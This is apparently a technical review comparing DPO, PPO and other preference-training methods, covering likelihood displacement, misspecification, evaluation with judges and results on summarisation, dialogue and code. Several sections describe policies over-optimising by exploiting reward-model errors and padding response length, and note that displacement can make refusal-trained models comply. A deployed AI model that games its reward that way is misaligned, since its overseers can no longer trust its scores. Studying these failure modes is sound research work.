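A fall in the likelihood of preferred responses isn't proof of damage on its own. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, point out that the reference model has often just had SFT on those responses, so they resemble its own samples. The average of log π − log π_ref over the reference model's samples is minus a KL divergence, so it can't be positive. The preferred responses must therefore become less likely on average as soon as the policy moves away from the reference model. In the paper's summarisation experiments, win rates rose as these likelihoods began to fall and dropped only after a certain point.

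The two findings are compatible. In general chat, many other responses are about as good as the preferred one, so displacement is often harmless. In refusal training, the main alternative to refusing is complying, so displacement can make the model comply with requests it was trained to refuse. A developer who sees the log-likelihood of preferred responses fall should therefore read samples to find out what has replaced them.

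### Probability on unseen responses

Xu and colleagues proved a more general result about responses outside the dataset. If a developer fits a reward model to the pairs and optimises it perfectly with PPO, any policy this produces also minimises the DPO loss. However, some policies that minimise the DPO loss cannot be produced this way.

The first half follows from DPO's derivation. The best policy for a reward model has implicit rewards equal to that model's scores, apart from a constant for each prompt. If the scores minimise the loss on the pairs, so does the policy. For the second half, Xu and colleagues give a counterexample with three responses and one preference pair, A over B.

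| Response | Reference model | Possible DPO result | PPO result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, preferred | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 |
| B, dispreferred | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| C, not in the data | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

Suppose response A is preferred to response B, and the reference model gives A and B equal probability and a third response, C, zero probability. If a and b are the policy's probabilities for A and B, the DPO loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β). This loss is zero once b is zero, even if A has a probability of only 0.1 and C has the rest. PPO can't produce this policy because the KL penalty for giving C any probability would be infinite.

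The counterexample requires C to have a reference probability of exactly zero, but language models give every response some probability, and DPO's derivation assumes this. If the reference probabilities are instead 0.495 for A and B and 0.01 for C, PPO can reach the same bad policy. The pair contains no information about C, so a reward model could happen to score C 0.61 above A, with B far below both. At β = 0.1, the best policy for those scores gives A a probability of about 0.1 and C about 0.9.

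The example also requires a fully minimised loss, which would take an infinite gap between A and B. Before that point, the loss itself doesn't favour C. If each response had its own parameter, DPO's gradient would raise A's, lower B's and leave C's unchanged, so C would become less likely relative to A. C can overtake A only because responses share the network's parameters, which is how "Yes" overtook "No" in the vector example.

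The theorem is therefore weak evidence that PPO is safer in practice. A better reason is that PPO's KL penalty also covers unseen responses.

Xu and colleagues also tested this with small networks on eight prompts and eight responses, using preference pairs that covered only some of the possibilities. DPO raised the probability of one unseen response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also mistakenly gave some unseen responses high scores, but PPO kept their probabilities low with the help of the KL penalty. The experiment shows that the problem can arise in ordinary training, without zero probabilities, but it doesn't measure how common the problem is in large models.

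Rafailov and colleagues found the same in a simplified version of token generation, where a small network chose among three actions at each step. They ran SFT on one preferred sequence, then trained on one preference pair with DPO, IPO or the hinge loss. All three losses moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

In real samples, a failure may look like meaningless text. Xu and colleagues used DPO to train a policy on correct and incorrect programs from CodeContest, a set of competitive programming problems. After one pass through the data, the policy wrote many meaningless snippets and solved none of the test problems, while the SFT model solved 15.2% and PPO 22.4%. They didn't trace the cause, but a policy that has shifted its probability to text unlike either response in a training pair would behave this way.

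A developer can detect the problem by measuring the KL divergence on the policy's own samples, since log ratios on the dataset may not reveal it. Running SFT on the preferred responses before DPO, using a larger β, and sampling pairs from the current policy all reduce the risk.

### When a model can't represent the best answer

The equivalence between DPO and RLHF assumes that the networks can represent the true reward and the best policy. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) examine what happens when the networks can't, assuming unlimited data and perfect optimisation. They measure success by the objective that both methods share, computed with the true reward.

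| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| Policy network can represent the best policy | Equal | DPO is at least as good |
| Policy network can't | RLHF is at least as good | Either can win |

When only the reward model is too limited, RLHF optimises a wrong reward, and DPO avoids this because it doesn't use a reward model. When only the policy is too limited, RLHF still finds the best available policy, but DPO finds the one whose implicit rewards best reproduce people's choices, which may be different. Shi and colleagues prove that online DPO doesn't always close this gap, even with a sampler designed to bring it closer to the RLHF objective. If both models are limited in exactly the same way, RLHF and offline DPO perform equally well, and online DPO can outperform both.

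Shi and colleagues argue that the policy is more likely to be limited than the reward model, because a reward model only has to score finished responses, while a policy has to capture how promising each continuation is at every token. That depends on both the reward and the reference model. Their argument is close to Swamy and colleagues' explanation that judging is easier to learn than generating.

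Results from small experiments with GPT-2-large matched the table. The experiments used an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. Some runs used a weaker policy, with the first half of its layers frozen, and some used a weaker reward model, with only its last layers trained. RLHF did better than online DPO with the weak policy and worse with the weak reward model. It also did worse when both were weakened, probably because the reward model was the weaker of the two. These experiments tested the theory under conditions designed to match it, so they don't show which case applies to a large assistant.

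The paper also argues that DPO needs more data than a reward model does. On an artificial task with two-token responses, where only k of d features affect the reward, a reward model's error can shrink in proportion to k · log d / n with n pairs, against d / n for DPO. With 10 relevant features out of 1,000, these rates are 69/n and 1,000/n, ignoring constants. But the faster rate needs an estimator that searches for the few relevant features, which is impractical at scale. The practical alternative's guaranteed error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, and it isn't below DPO's at the dataset sizes the proof covers. The GPT-2 experiments give more direct support, since the reward model outperformed DPO's implicit reward as the team reduced the data from 9,000 pairs to 1,000.

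### How DPO can favour the wrong response

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example of how a limited policy goes wrong. An estimator is misspecified when none of the models it can fit is true. In that case, DPO fits the implicit reward that best matches people's choices, weighting each type of comparison by its share of the data.

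Suppose three responses have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one parameter, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where each response has a probability of one third. Changing θ to make the first response more likely makes the second less likely, and vice versa.

Now suppose nearly all the pairs compare the first response with the third. People prefer the first, and the policy can match this preference only by raising θ. The table shows the effect of raising and lowering θ by 0.5.

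| | Response 1 (reward 2) | Response 2 (reward 3) | Response 3 (reward 1) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, θ = 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| DPO's direction, θ = 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 1.88 |
| RLHF's direction, θ = −0.5 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 2.20 |

DPO makes the best response less likely and lowers the average reward, even with unlimited data and labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model. If most pairs compared the first two responses instead, DPO would correctly lower θ. RLHF with an accurate reward model lowers θ in either case, because it compares average rewards.

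The example is extremely restrictive, with one parameter for three responses. A language model has billions of parameters but vastly more possible responses, so some misspecification is certain. The example doesn't show how much harm that misspecification does. The analysis also assumes a large β, which keeps the policy close to the reference model.

The paper's remedy, AuxDPO, adds a trainable offset to the implicit reward of every response in the training data. The offsets absorb the part of the reward that the policy can't represent, and a penalty keeps them from absorbing anything that should change the policy. In the example, the first two responses must therefore have equal offsets. Offsets of 2.5, 2.5 and 1 plus implicit rewards of −0.5, 0.5 and 0 give the true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. Those implicit rewards correspond to a negative θ, as in RLHF.

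Gopalan and colleagues tested AuxDPO with Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions. They trained the model on either UltraFeedback or pairs of correct and incorrect answers to other MMLU-Pro questions.

| Method | Accuracy after UltraFeedback | Accuracy after MMLU-Pro pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| DPO | 27.1% | 46.6% |
| IPO | 31.7% | 47.2% |
| DPO-Positive | 32.6% | 48.3% |
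| AuxDPO | 39.3% | 52.0% |

The gains are large, but they come from the paper that introduced the method. This comparison didn't include RLHF, so it doesn't test whether AuxDPO reaches the RLHF solution.

Misspecification has no single sign in the logs. One practical check is to group held-out pairs by type, such as safety and helpfulness, and see whether accuracy on one group falls as accuracy on another rises. If changing the mixture of pairs reverses the result, the policy probably can't satisfy both groups at once. Rebalancing the pairs or training more of the network may help. In PPO, the corresponding problem is a reward model too limited to represent what people want, which its accuracy on the same groups can reveal.

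### Over-optimisation without a reward model

PPO over-optimises by exploiting errors in its reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this by using one reward model in place of human labellers to label training data for a second, then optimising a policy against the second. Offline DPO can over-optimise too, even though it has no separate reward model.

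Rafailov and colleagues found that, for three direct losses, the policy's win rate against the dataset's summaries, as judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the reference model. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the TL;DR summarization dataset, using DPO, IPO and the hinge loss with a reference model, each at seven values of β.

A formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also described the win rates well:

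R(d) = d · (a − b · log d), where d = √KL

The constants a and b are fitted to the data, and the curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). A quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the result supports a rise followed by a fall, but not this exact formula.

With a weak KL constraint, most runs did best after a quarter of the first pass through the data. The 1-billion-parameter model drifted furthest and declined almost at once. IPO stayed closer to the reference model than the other losses at the same β, and at 6.9 billion parameters it showed little or no over-optimisation. This result partly supports IPO's design, although the same β doesn't impose the same constraint under different losses.

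The usual training metrics, the loss and the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly, did not predict the win rate among models of the same size. PPO's logs are more informative, because a rising reward with a very large KL divergence is suspicious.

Early stopping and a larger β are the obvious remedies. Both require evaluating several checkpoints, including some from early in the first pass.

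### Length exploitation

Excess length is the easiest form of over-optimisation to see. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with DPO. Preferred responses in the data were only slightly longer than dispreferred ones (79.6 tokens against 75.7 on HH, and 37.9 against 35.2 on TL;DR). But the DPO policies produced answers about twice as long on average, and a smaller β made them even longer.

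The implicit reward explains how a small bias could grow so much. It had little or no correlation with length on responses from the dataset, but length explained 30–46% of its variation on the policy's own responses. Held-out pairs come from the same dataset, so checking the implicit reward on them would have missed the bias.

Park and colleagues' remedy is to subtract α · |y| from the reward in the shared objective, where |y| is the response's length in tokens. Repeating DPO's derivation gives

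−log σ(β · h + α · (|y⁺| − |y⁻|))

In the earlier example, β · h was 0.5 and the loss was 0.474. With α = 0.05, the loss becomes 0.576 if the preferred response has 20 tokens and the other has 25, or 0.387 if the lengths are swapped. Training thus gives more weight to pairs in which people preferred the shorter response, since length can't explain that choice.

On HH, ordinary DPO nearly doubled the response length and reached its best win rate within the first 10% of a pass. The regularised run kept improving over two passes and ended with a higher win rate, responses about half as long and less than 40% of the KL divergence. At a given β, regularisation didn't significantly change win rates on HH or TL;DR, even though GPT-4 tends to favour long answers. Park and colleagues report improvements in win rate of close to 20% on HH and 15% on TL;DR when comparing policies with responses of similar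 length.

Park and colleagues suggest that length exploitation causes DPO's early peak. Rafailov and colleagues, including Park, later found that it can't be the whole explanation. On TL;DR, length-regularised policies still got worse as they moved further from the reference model, possibly more than unregularised ones did. Penalising length removes one shortcut, but the policy can still exploit others. Weaker models and policies with a tighter KL limit relied more on length, perhaps because it is easy to learn.

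Other remedies change how the loss counts tokens. SimPO averages the log-likelihood over a response's tokens, and *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reduces the part of the likelihood that comes from extra length, which shortened responses by 10–40%. PPO also lengthens responses when its reward model gives long ones higher scores, and developers can subtract the same length penalty from its reward.

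### What to watch during a run

A developer can set aside a few hundred prompts and some held-out pairs before training, then track these quantities at regular checkpoints:

- Log-likelihood of preferred and dispreferred responses, plotted separately. If the preferred line keeps falling, read samples before training further.
- KL divergence on the policy's own samples. A sharp rise calls for an earlier checkpoint or a larger β.
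- Average response length, and the share of responses that reach the length limit. Compare both with the SFT model from the first few hundred steps onwards.
- Win rate against the SFT model among responses of similar length. This should decide which checkpoint to keep.
- Refusal rate on unsafe prompts, even when the training data are about something else.
- Ranking accuracy by type of pair. The overall figure can hide a group that is getting worse.

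## Comparisons on summarisation

In 2023, SLiC-HF and DPO each performed slightly better than PPO at summarising Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. Neither result shows that the direct loss caused the lead. Later researchers who reran PPO found that it performed better than DPO with some models and worse with others.

### SLiC-HF against PPO

Zhao and colleagues compared their summaries with stored ones from Stiennon and colleagues' PPO policy, written three years earlier. As in the team's four-way test, three crowdworkers judged each pair and rated quality out of 5, without knowing which model wrote which summary.

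| Zhao and colleagues' model | Stiennon and colleagues' model | Average words | Preferred | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, 770M | SFT, 6B | 23.7 v 24.6 | 56% v 44% | 3.59 v 3.48 |
| SLiC-HF, 770M, with 11B ranking model | PPO, 6B | 36.9 v 33.0 | 66% v 34% | 3.85 v 3.61 |
| SLiC-HF, 770M, with 11B reward model | PPO, 6B | 38.4 v 33.0 | 56% v 44% | 3.78 v 3.70 |

Only the 66% result is statistically significant. If these tests used 100 posts each, as the team's four-way test did, the 95% confidence interval around 56% would be about 46% to 66%.

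Reusing stored summaries allowed SLiC-HF to be compared with the original PPO policy rather than a hasty reproduction, but it also meant that almost everything else about the two models differed. T5 uses one network to read the post and another to write the summary, while Stiennon and colleagues' model uses a single network for both. The models were also pretrained on different text.

Comparing the SFT models gives a rough idea of how much these differences mattered. Zhao and colleagues' SFT model led the one PPO started from by 56% to 44%, and SLiC-HF with a reward model led PPO by the same amount. If the SFT lead was real, that version of SLiC-HF improved its starting model about as much as PPO did. Using the Bradley-Terry formula to remove the SFT lead from the 66% result leaves about 60%. This correction is rough because the SFT lead could be due to chance.

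Another problem is that SLiC-HF's summaries were 12% to 16% longer than PPO's. Among summaries of similar length, the two methods did about equally well. But length can't explain why the ranking model worked better than the reward model, because the version with the reward model wrote the longest summaries and had the smaller lead.

The 11-billion-parameter judges seem less of an unfair advantage than their size suggests, since Zhao and colleagues report that the judges were about as accurate as Stiennon and colleagues' 6-billion-parameter reward model. The comparison is therefore good evidence that a small model trained with SLiC-HF can match a much larger PPO policy on this task, though only weak evidence that the SLiC-HF loss is better than PPO.

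### DPO against PPO

In a more controlled test, Rafailov and colleagues used DPO and PPO to fine-tune the same SFT model, a version of the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, on the same human preferences. GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries above the human references about 61% of the time and PPO's about 57%.

DPO may have beaten PPO in the DPO paper because PPO was poorly tuned. The paper's comparison with another baseline, which uses no reinforcement learning, partly addresses this concern. This baseline samples up to 128 summaries per post from the SFT model and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. DPO's best win rate was also higher than this baseline's best, but the comparison doesn't show how well a better PPO run would have done.

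Both figures are for a sampling temperature of 0, at which the model always picks its most probable next token. Higher temperatures make it more likely to pick less probable tokens. DPO's win rate stayed fairly stable as the temperature rose, but PPO's could fall to that of the original GPT-J model. People preferred the PPO policy's summaries at temperature 1 to its summaries at temperature 0 only 17% of the time. Changing PPO's temperature therefore made far more difference than switching from PPO to DPO.

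Twenty-five volunteers, mostly computer science students and recent graduates at Stanford, also compared the two methods directly, judging 25 pairs each. They preferred DPO at temperature 0.25 to PPO at temperature 0 in 58% of 272 judgements.

Two people judged nearly every pair and agreed 65% of the time, somewhat more than chance, so the judgements weren't fully independent. Allowing for this widens the 95% interval to about 51% to 65%, from roughly 52% to 64% assuming independence. DPO probably beat this PPO policy, but the lead could be very small, and the interval doesn't account for variation between training runs of either method.

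### How far to trust the judge

The same human study tested GPT-4 as a judge. The table shows how often each judge preferred the listed summaries to those of PPO at temperature 0. The concise prompt includes the added question about conciseness.

| Summaries compared with PPO at temperature 0 | GPT-4, simple prompt | GPT-4, concise prompt | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, temperature 0.25 | 47% | 54% | 58% |
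| SFT, temperature 0.25 | 27% | 32% | 43% |
| PPO, temperature 1 | 13% | 12% | 17% |

On individual pairs, GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. With the concise prompt, the rates were 67% and 65% on the DPO pairs, and 85% and 87% on the easier pairs in the last row.

GPT-4 can agree with people on most pairs and still give inaccurate win rates. In all three comparisons, it gave PPO at temperature 0 more wins than people did, and in the comparison with the SFT model the difference was at least 11 points. Judging more posts would not remove this consistent bias. With the simple prompt, GPT-4 agreed with people on 70% of the DPO pairs, slightly more than with the concise prompt, but it preferred PPO overall while people preferred DPO.

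Rafailov and colleagues also used the human study to help choose the concise prompt for their main results, so the study is not an independent check on that prompt.

Newer judges still give different results. *GVPO* (2025), which proposes a different training method, had several judges assess the same DPO model on TL;DR. The model scored 25% with DeepSeek-R1, 31% with GPT-4o, 40% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34% with crowdworkers. Policies with similar scores from a reward model can also have different win rates when a general-purpose model is the judge. In *RED* (2024), which spreads each response's reward over its tokens, two policies had reward scores of 0.222 and 0.205, but their win rates were 65.5% and 52.0% when judged by GPT-4.

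### Running PPO again

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) provides the most informative later comparison. It builds on the PPO code that Huang and colleagues published with their TL;DR reproduction. A public reward model with 8 billion parameters replaced human raters. It labelled pairs of summaries from each SFT model, and later scored the trained policies' summaries against the reference summaries. PPO used a separate, smaller reward model trained on the labelled pairs.

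| Starting model | SFT | DPO | PPO | PPO with corrected reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 43.7% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6% | 76.1% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 64.8% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B (GRPO in place of PPO) | 27.5% | 70.3% | 64.9% | 79.8% |

PPO led by 19 points with the smallest model and trailed by 17 with Pythia 2.8B. The first result is more reliable because it averages three runs, with standard deviations below 3 points, while the others are single runs.

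In the table, the 2.8-billion-parameter PPO policy scored well below the 1-billion-parameter one, even though its SFT model was better. This looks more like a poor PPO run than an effect of size, so the table doesn't support the claim that DPO overtakes reinforcement learning as models grow.

Tuning made a large difference. In a test with Pythia 1B, measuring the KL penalty from a more recent policy instead of the SFT model raised PPO's win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%. That gain is about twice DPO's lead over PPO in the 2023 comparison with reference summaries. Adjusting β also helped, but the PPO runs in the table used the default of 0.05. The team also made an allowance for DPO, whose summaries got worse with longer training, by reporting its results after 100,000 samples, compared with 300,000 for PPO.

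The last column shows the paper's own method. To keep the reward model reliable as the policy drifts, the method pauses PPO and retrains the reward model on the original pairs, giving more weight to those the current policy would be likely to write. It needs no new human labels. With this correction, including the change to the KL penalty, PPO or GRPO beat DPO with all four models. As usual, the test comes from the paper that introduced the method, but the result at least shows that ordinary PPO had not learned all it could from the pairs.

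DPO did better than the online methods with few labelled pairs and worse with more. One plausible reason is that a reward model trained on very little data makes mistakes that PPO then exploits.

The main limitation is that the same model supplied the labels and judged the results. Neither method had privileged access to that model, so the comparison is fair in this respect. However, it measures how well each method learned one model's preferences, which are much more consistent than those of human raters.

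*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) also trained PPO and DPO on TL;DR, but its results contradict the 2023 finding about temperature. DPO again improved as the temperature fell, but PPO got worse. The paper suggests that PPO got worse because it was trained on samples drawn at temperature 1. PPO's sharp decline at high temperatures in 2023 was therefore probably specific to that policy.

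The paper also derives upper limits on how far each method can fall short of the best policy, which help to explain why these comparisons disagree. PPO's limit grows with the error in its reward model, while DPO's grows with the mismatch between its reference model and the policy that wrote the responses in the pairs. A weak reward model therefore puts PPO at a disadvantage, and pairs from many models unlike its reference model, as in the original TL;DR data, put DPO at a disadvantage. These are worst-case limits, so they indicate what each method is sensitive to, not which will perform better.

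Two papers from 2024 offer weaker evidence against DPO. *The Importance of Online Data* introduced HyPO, which is DPO plus a KL penalty measured on the policy's own samples. With Pythia models of 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, HyPO beat DPO but had a lower win rate than PPO did in another paper with a similar setup. In *RED*, a Llama 3 model trained with DPO did worse than the SFT model it started from. The paper attributes this to low-quality pairs, but the DPO run may also just have needed different settings.

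### From Reddit posts to news

Rafailov and colleagues tested their DPO and PPO policies, both trained on Reddit posts, on news articles from the CNN/DailyMail dataset without further training. At temperature 0, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the references 36% of the time and PPO's 26% of the time. At 0.25, the figures were 31% and 23%. DPO's lead was wider than on Reddit, although PPO's training used additional Reddit posts that DPO's did not. However, the test compared only one policy of each kind and used no human raters, and GPT-4 usually preferred the references to either policy's summaries.

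In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) ran a much broader version of this test. They used adapters to train Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 3 7B with five methods, and had GPT-5-nano compare the summaries with human references. The table shows win rates for models trained with SFT on Reddit summaries and then on Reddit preference pairs.

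| Method | Llama, Reddit | Llama, news | Olmo, Reddit | Olmo, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 59.6% | 36.1% | 43.1% | 39.0% |
| DPO | 85.2% | 38.3% | 41.1% | 40.1% |
| KTO | 81.1% | 51.1% | 40.9% | 39.6% |
| ORPO | 61.0% | 35.3% | 67.3% | 54.0% |
| PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% | 48.2% | 41.7% |
| GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% | 51.1% | 42.8% |

The Llama results suggest that DPO learns the Reddit task best but transfers badly, while PPO and GRPO transfer well. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that offline methods are brittle when the type of text changes. Their other runs don't fit this so neatly. Without the SFT stage, DPO's news score with Llama rose from 38.3% to 58.1%, close to PPO's. When the SFT data included both Reddit and news summaries, DPO transferred better than either reinforcement learning method:

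| After SFT on Reddit and news | Llama, Reddit | Llama, news | Olmo, Reddit | Olmo, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 87.7% | 68.5% | 87.8% | 66.9% |
| PPO | 62.5% | 58.1% | 46.3% | 42.9% |
| GRPO | 67.9% | 60.7% | 72.5% | 55.9% |

Changing only the SFT data raised DPO's score with Olmo on Reddit from 41.1% to 87.8%, so the low score was evidently due to that setup rather than a limit of DPO. With Llama, SFT on news followed directly by DPO on Reddit pairs gave 67.8% on Reddit and 56.8% on news. Adding SFT on Reddit between the two stages raised these scores to 91.9% and 65.6%. Choices about SFT can therefore determine which preference method appears to transfer best.

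There is also good reason to doubt that PPO was well tuned. With Llama, PPO lowered the SFT model's win rate on Reddit from 59.6% to 44.3%, even though it was training on that task. The batch size was 64, against 512 in Huang and colleagues' successful runs. The discount factor was 0.99 instead of the usual 1, so the first token of a 50-token summary received only about 61% of the credit for the final score. In the paper's separate safety test, Olmo trained with PPO after SFT on mixed data gave safe responses to 36.6% of cybercrime prompts, compared with 35.9% for the original base model and 45.0% for GRPO. PPO's results in this paper are therefore a poor guide to what PPO can do. GRPO, which at least stayed above its SFT model on Reddit, better represents reinforcement learning here.

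Question answering was less sensitive to the change of domain. Llama trained with SFT and DPO on engineering questions lost only 2 points when it answered cooking questions, compared with a loss of 47 points between Reddit and news. But the true loss may be larger than 2 points, because the judge often accepted cooking answers written in the style of an engineer.

#### Training on a larger model's summaries

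The highest news scores came from training on pseudo-labels, which are preference labels not given by humans. Llama 3.3 70B wrote up to three summaries of each news article, and the team marked each one as preferred to the human reference. They then used these data for both SFT and preference training. With the Llama student, news win rates rose to 83.4% for SFT alone, 83.0% for KTO, 82.4% for ORPO, 80.2% for GRPO, 78.5% for DPO and 61.4% for PPO.

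These figures exaggerate the improvement. The training data label the human references as the worse summaries, and the win rate measures how often the judge prefers the student's summary to a human reference. In a check on a sample of pairs, the judge already preferred the larger model's summaries to the references 96.5% of the time. The student therefore learned to write the kind of summary this judge prefers, and SFT was enough to teach it. Training on a tenth of the data worked about as well.

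The summaries also became more alike. Karouzos and colleagues generated 16 summaries for each of 500 prompts and measured how much they differed in meaning, with 0 indicating no difference.

| Llama, tested on news | SFT | DPO | KTO | ORPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Reddit only | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Trained on pseudo-labels | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

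Students trained on pseudo-labels often copied the larger model's template, "The article discusses" followed by "The author argues". About 10% of their summaries used such phrases, compared with 0.2% for models trained on Reddit. The judge did not penalise this because each summary reads well by itself.

The paper's claim that online reinforcement learning preserves diversity holds for the pseudo-labelled models, but among the models trained only on Reddit, PPO had the lowest diversity. Low diversity is a serious drawback for creative writing but a minor one for summarisation, where a model usually needs to produce one accurate summary.

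### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

Both methods should start from the same SFT model and train on the same preference pairs. The comparison should include the SFT model's win rate, because a policy that scores below it suggests a failed run. PPO's reward model should come from the same base model as the policy, unless the direct method also uses the stronger model, as SLiC-HF does when it ranks samples. The test should also be run with pairs from the SFT model and again with pairs from other models, because DPO has more trouble with the second kind.

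Researchers should give each method the same number of tuning runs, including runs that vary β and the learning rate. They should use validation posts to choose the settings, checkpoint and sampling temperature, then train the final version with several random seeds and report results at several temperatures.

The judge used for the final comparison should differ from any used to label the training pairs or choose the checkpoint. Readers also need win rates at equal summary length and the wording of the judge's prompt.

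A human evaluation has to be large enough to detect the difference it is meant to measure. If people truly prefer one method's summaries 58% of the time, the evaluation needs about 300 independent judgements to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. For a true preference of 54%, it needs about 1,200. Collecting one judgement on each of many posts is more efficient than collecting several on the same post, because people who read the same two summaries tend to agree.

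## Comparisons on dialogue and general assistants

PPO did slightly better than DPO in the two most detailed academic comparisons on dialogue and general assistants, both from 2024. The choice of preference data mattered at least as much as the algorithm in both. Developers who publish their recipes have mostly chosen DPO, because it takes less compute and because PPO did no better in their own tests.

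### The first test on HH

"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model Is Secretly a Reward Model" (2023) tested DPO on the HH dialogues with one human message and one model reply. Pythia 2.8B was fine-tuned on the preferred responses and then trained with DPO, and GPT-4 compared the resulting model's responses with the preferred responses in the test set.

DPO was the only computationally efficient method that beat those preferred responses. It also did about as well as "best of 128", a baseline also used in the summarisation test, in which a reward model picks the best of 128 samples. Generating that many samples for every answer takes far too much computation for everyday use. Drawing more than 128 brought no further gain.

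The test included no working PPO policy. The team tried a public 6-billion-parameter Pythia model that other developers had trained on HH with PPO, but found no prompt or sampling temperature at which it beat the untuned 2.8-billion-parameter model. They therefore used best of 128 as a rough stand-in for PPO, reasoning that both methods optimize the same learned reward. The result shows that DPO works on dialogue, but does not compare it directly with PPO.

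Best of 128 also stays close to the SFT model. Picking the best of N samples gives a policy whose KL divergence from that model is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, or 3.9 for N = 128. PPO can go much further, and Stiennon and colleagues' policy reached a KL divergence of 19 on TL;DR. The extra distance could bring better responses or over-optimisation, so a PPO policy might have been a stronger or weaker opponent than best of 128.

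### PPO against DPO on HH

Xu and colleagues made the direct comparison a year later with Llama 2 7B. They scored the policies with an OpenAssistant reward model that was not used in training. They also had GPT-4 judge responses to 100 test prompts. They showed GPT-4 each pair in both orders and counted contradictory verdicts as a tie.

The comparison included two other direct methods from 2023, both designed for ranked lists of responses. RRHF applies a hinge loss with no margin to the average log-likelihood per token, so the ranking loss on a pair is zero once the better response is at least as likely as the other. Preference ranking optimisation (PRO) trains the model to pick the best response from the whole list, then the best of the remainder, and so on. Both add an SFT loss on the best response. The table shows how often GPT-4 judged each method to have won or lost, and the remaining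 verdicts were ties.

| Method | Evaluation reward | Beat preferred response | Lost to preferred response | Beat SFT model | Lost to SFT model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.532 | – | – | – | – |
| RRHF | 0.523 | 28% | 39% | 29% | 34% |
| PRO | 0.529 | 37% | 37% | 34% | 33% |
| DPO | 0.611 | 55% | 24% | 53% | 16% |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | 55% | 27% | 54% | 13% |
| PPO | 0.718 | 57% | 22% | 58% | 13% |

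RRHF and PRO didn't improve on the SFT model. HH has only two responses per prompt, which may put methods built for longer lists at a disadvantage. Xu and colleagues list their training settings for DPO and PPO but not for RRHF and PRO, so it is unclear how much effort went into tuning either method.

GPT-4 and human raters also compared PPO's responses directly with those of DPO and iterative DPO. Four people judged each pair.

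| Comparison | Judge | PPO better | Tie | PPO worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO and DPO | GPT-4 | 42% | 28% | 30% |
| PPO and DPO | People | 45% | 26% | 29% |
| PPO and iterative DPO | GPT-4 | 36% | 36% | 28% |
| PPO and iterative DPO | People | 38% | 29% | 33% |

PPO won every comparison, but 100 prompts are too few to be sure that it is better. If PPO and DPO were equally good, GPT-4's judgments would still split at least as unevenly as 42 to 30 about one time in five. GPT-4's preference for PPO over iterative DPO is even weaker. GPT-4 and the human raters also agreed on only about 60% of pairs.

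The methods differ more clearly in their reward scores. When Xu and colleagues varied β, PPO's worst score (0.629) was higher than DPO's best (0.611), so a better β would not have closed the gap. They also tried several batch sizes for DPO but only one learning rate, and Ethayarajh and colleagues found that DPO was most sensitive to learning rate.

The scores probably exaggerate PPO's lead, though. PPO and iterative DPO were both trained using a reward model, and a second reward model may share some of the first one's biases. Iterative DPO scored well above DPO, but it did no better than DPO when GPT-4 compared each method's responses with the preferred responses.

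The range of the preference data mattered about as much as the algorithm. When the team trained on only one of HH's helpfulness subsets, PPO's score fell from 0.718 to 0.602, slightly below DPO's score with the full dataset. DPO's fell from 0.615 to 0.544, barely above the SFT model's. On SafeRLHF, PPO and iterative DPO were both almost always safe, but PPO was more helpful.

### Programming, with test cases as the reward

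The largest gaps in the same paper are in competitive programming. On CodeContest, the model wrote 1,000 programs for each problem, ran them on the public tests and submitted 10. On APPS, it had five attempts at each problem. The table shows the share of problems solved on CodeContest and on the introductory problems in APPS.

| Test and model | SFT | Offline DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
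| CodeContest, 34B | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |
| APPS, 34B | 38.6% | – | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| APPS, 13B | 33.7% | – | 33.0% | 36.4% |
| APPS, 7B | 30.0% | – | 20.9% | 29.4% |

These results are weak evidence about learning from human preferences, because nobody compared any programs. PPO's reward depended on whether a program passed real test cases. There was no learned reward model, so PPO couldn't exploit one's mistakes, which is one of the main risks of RLHF.

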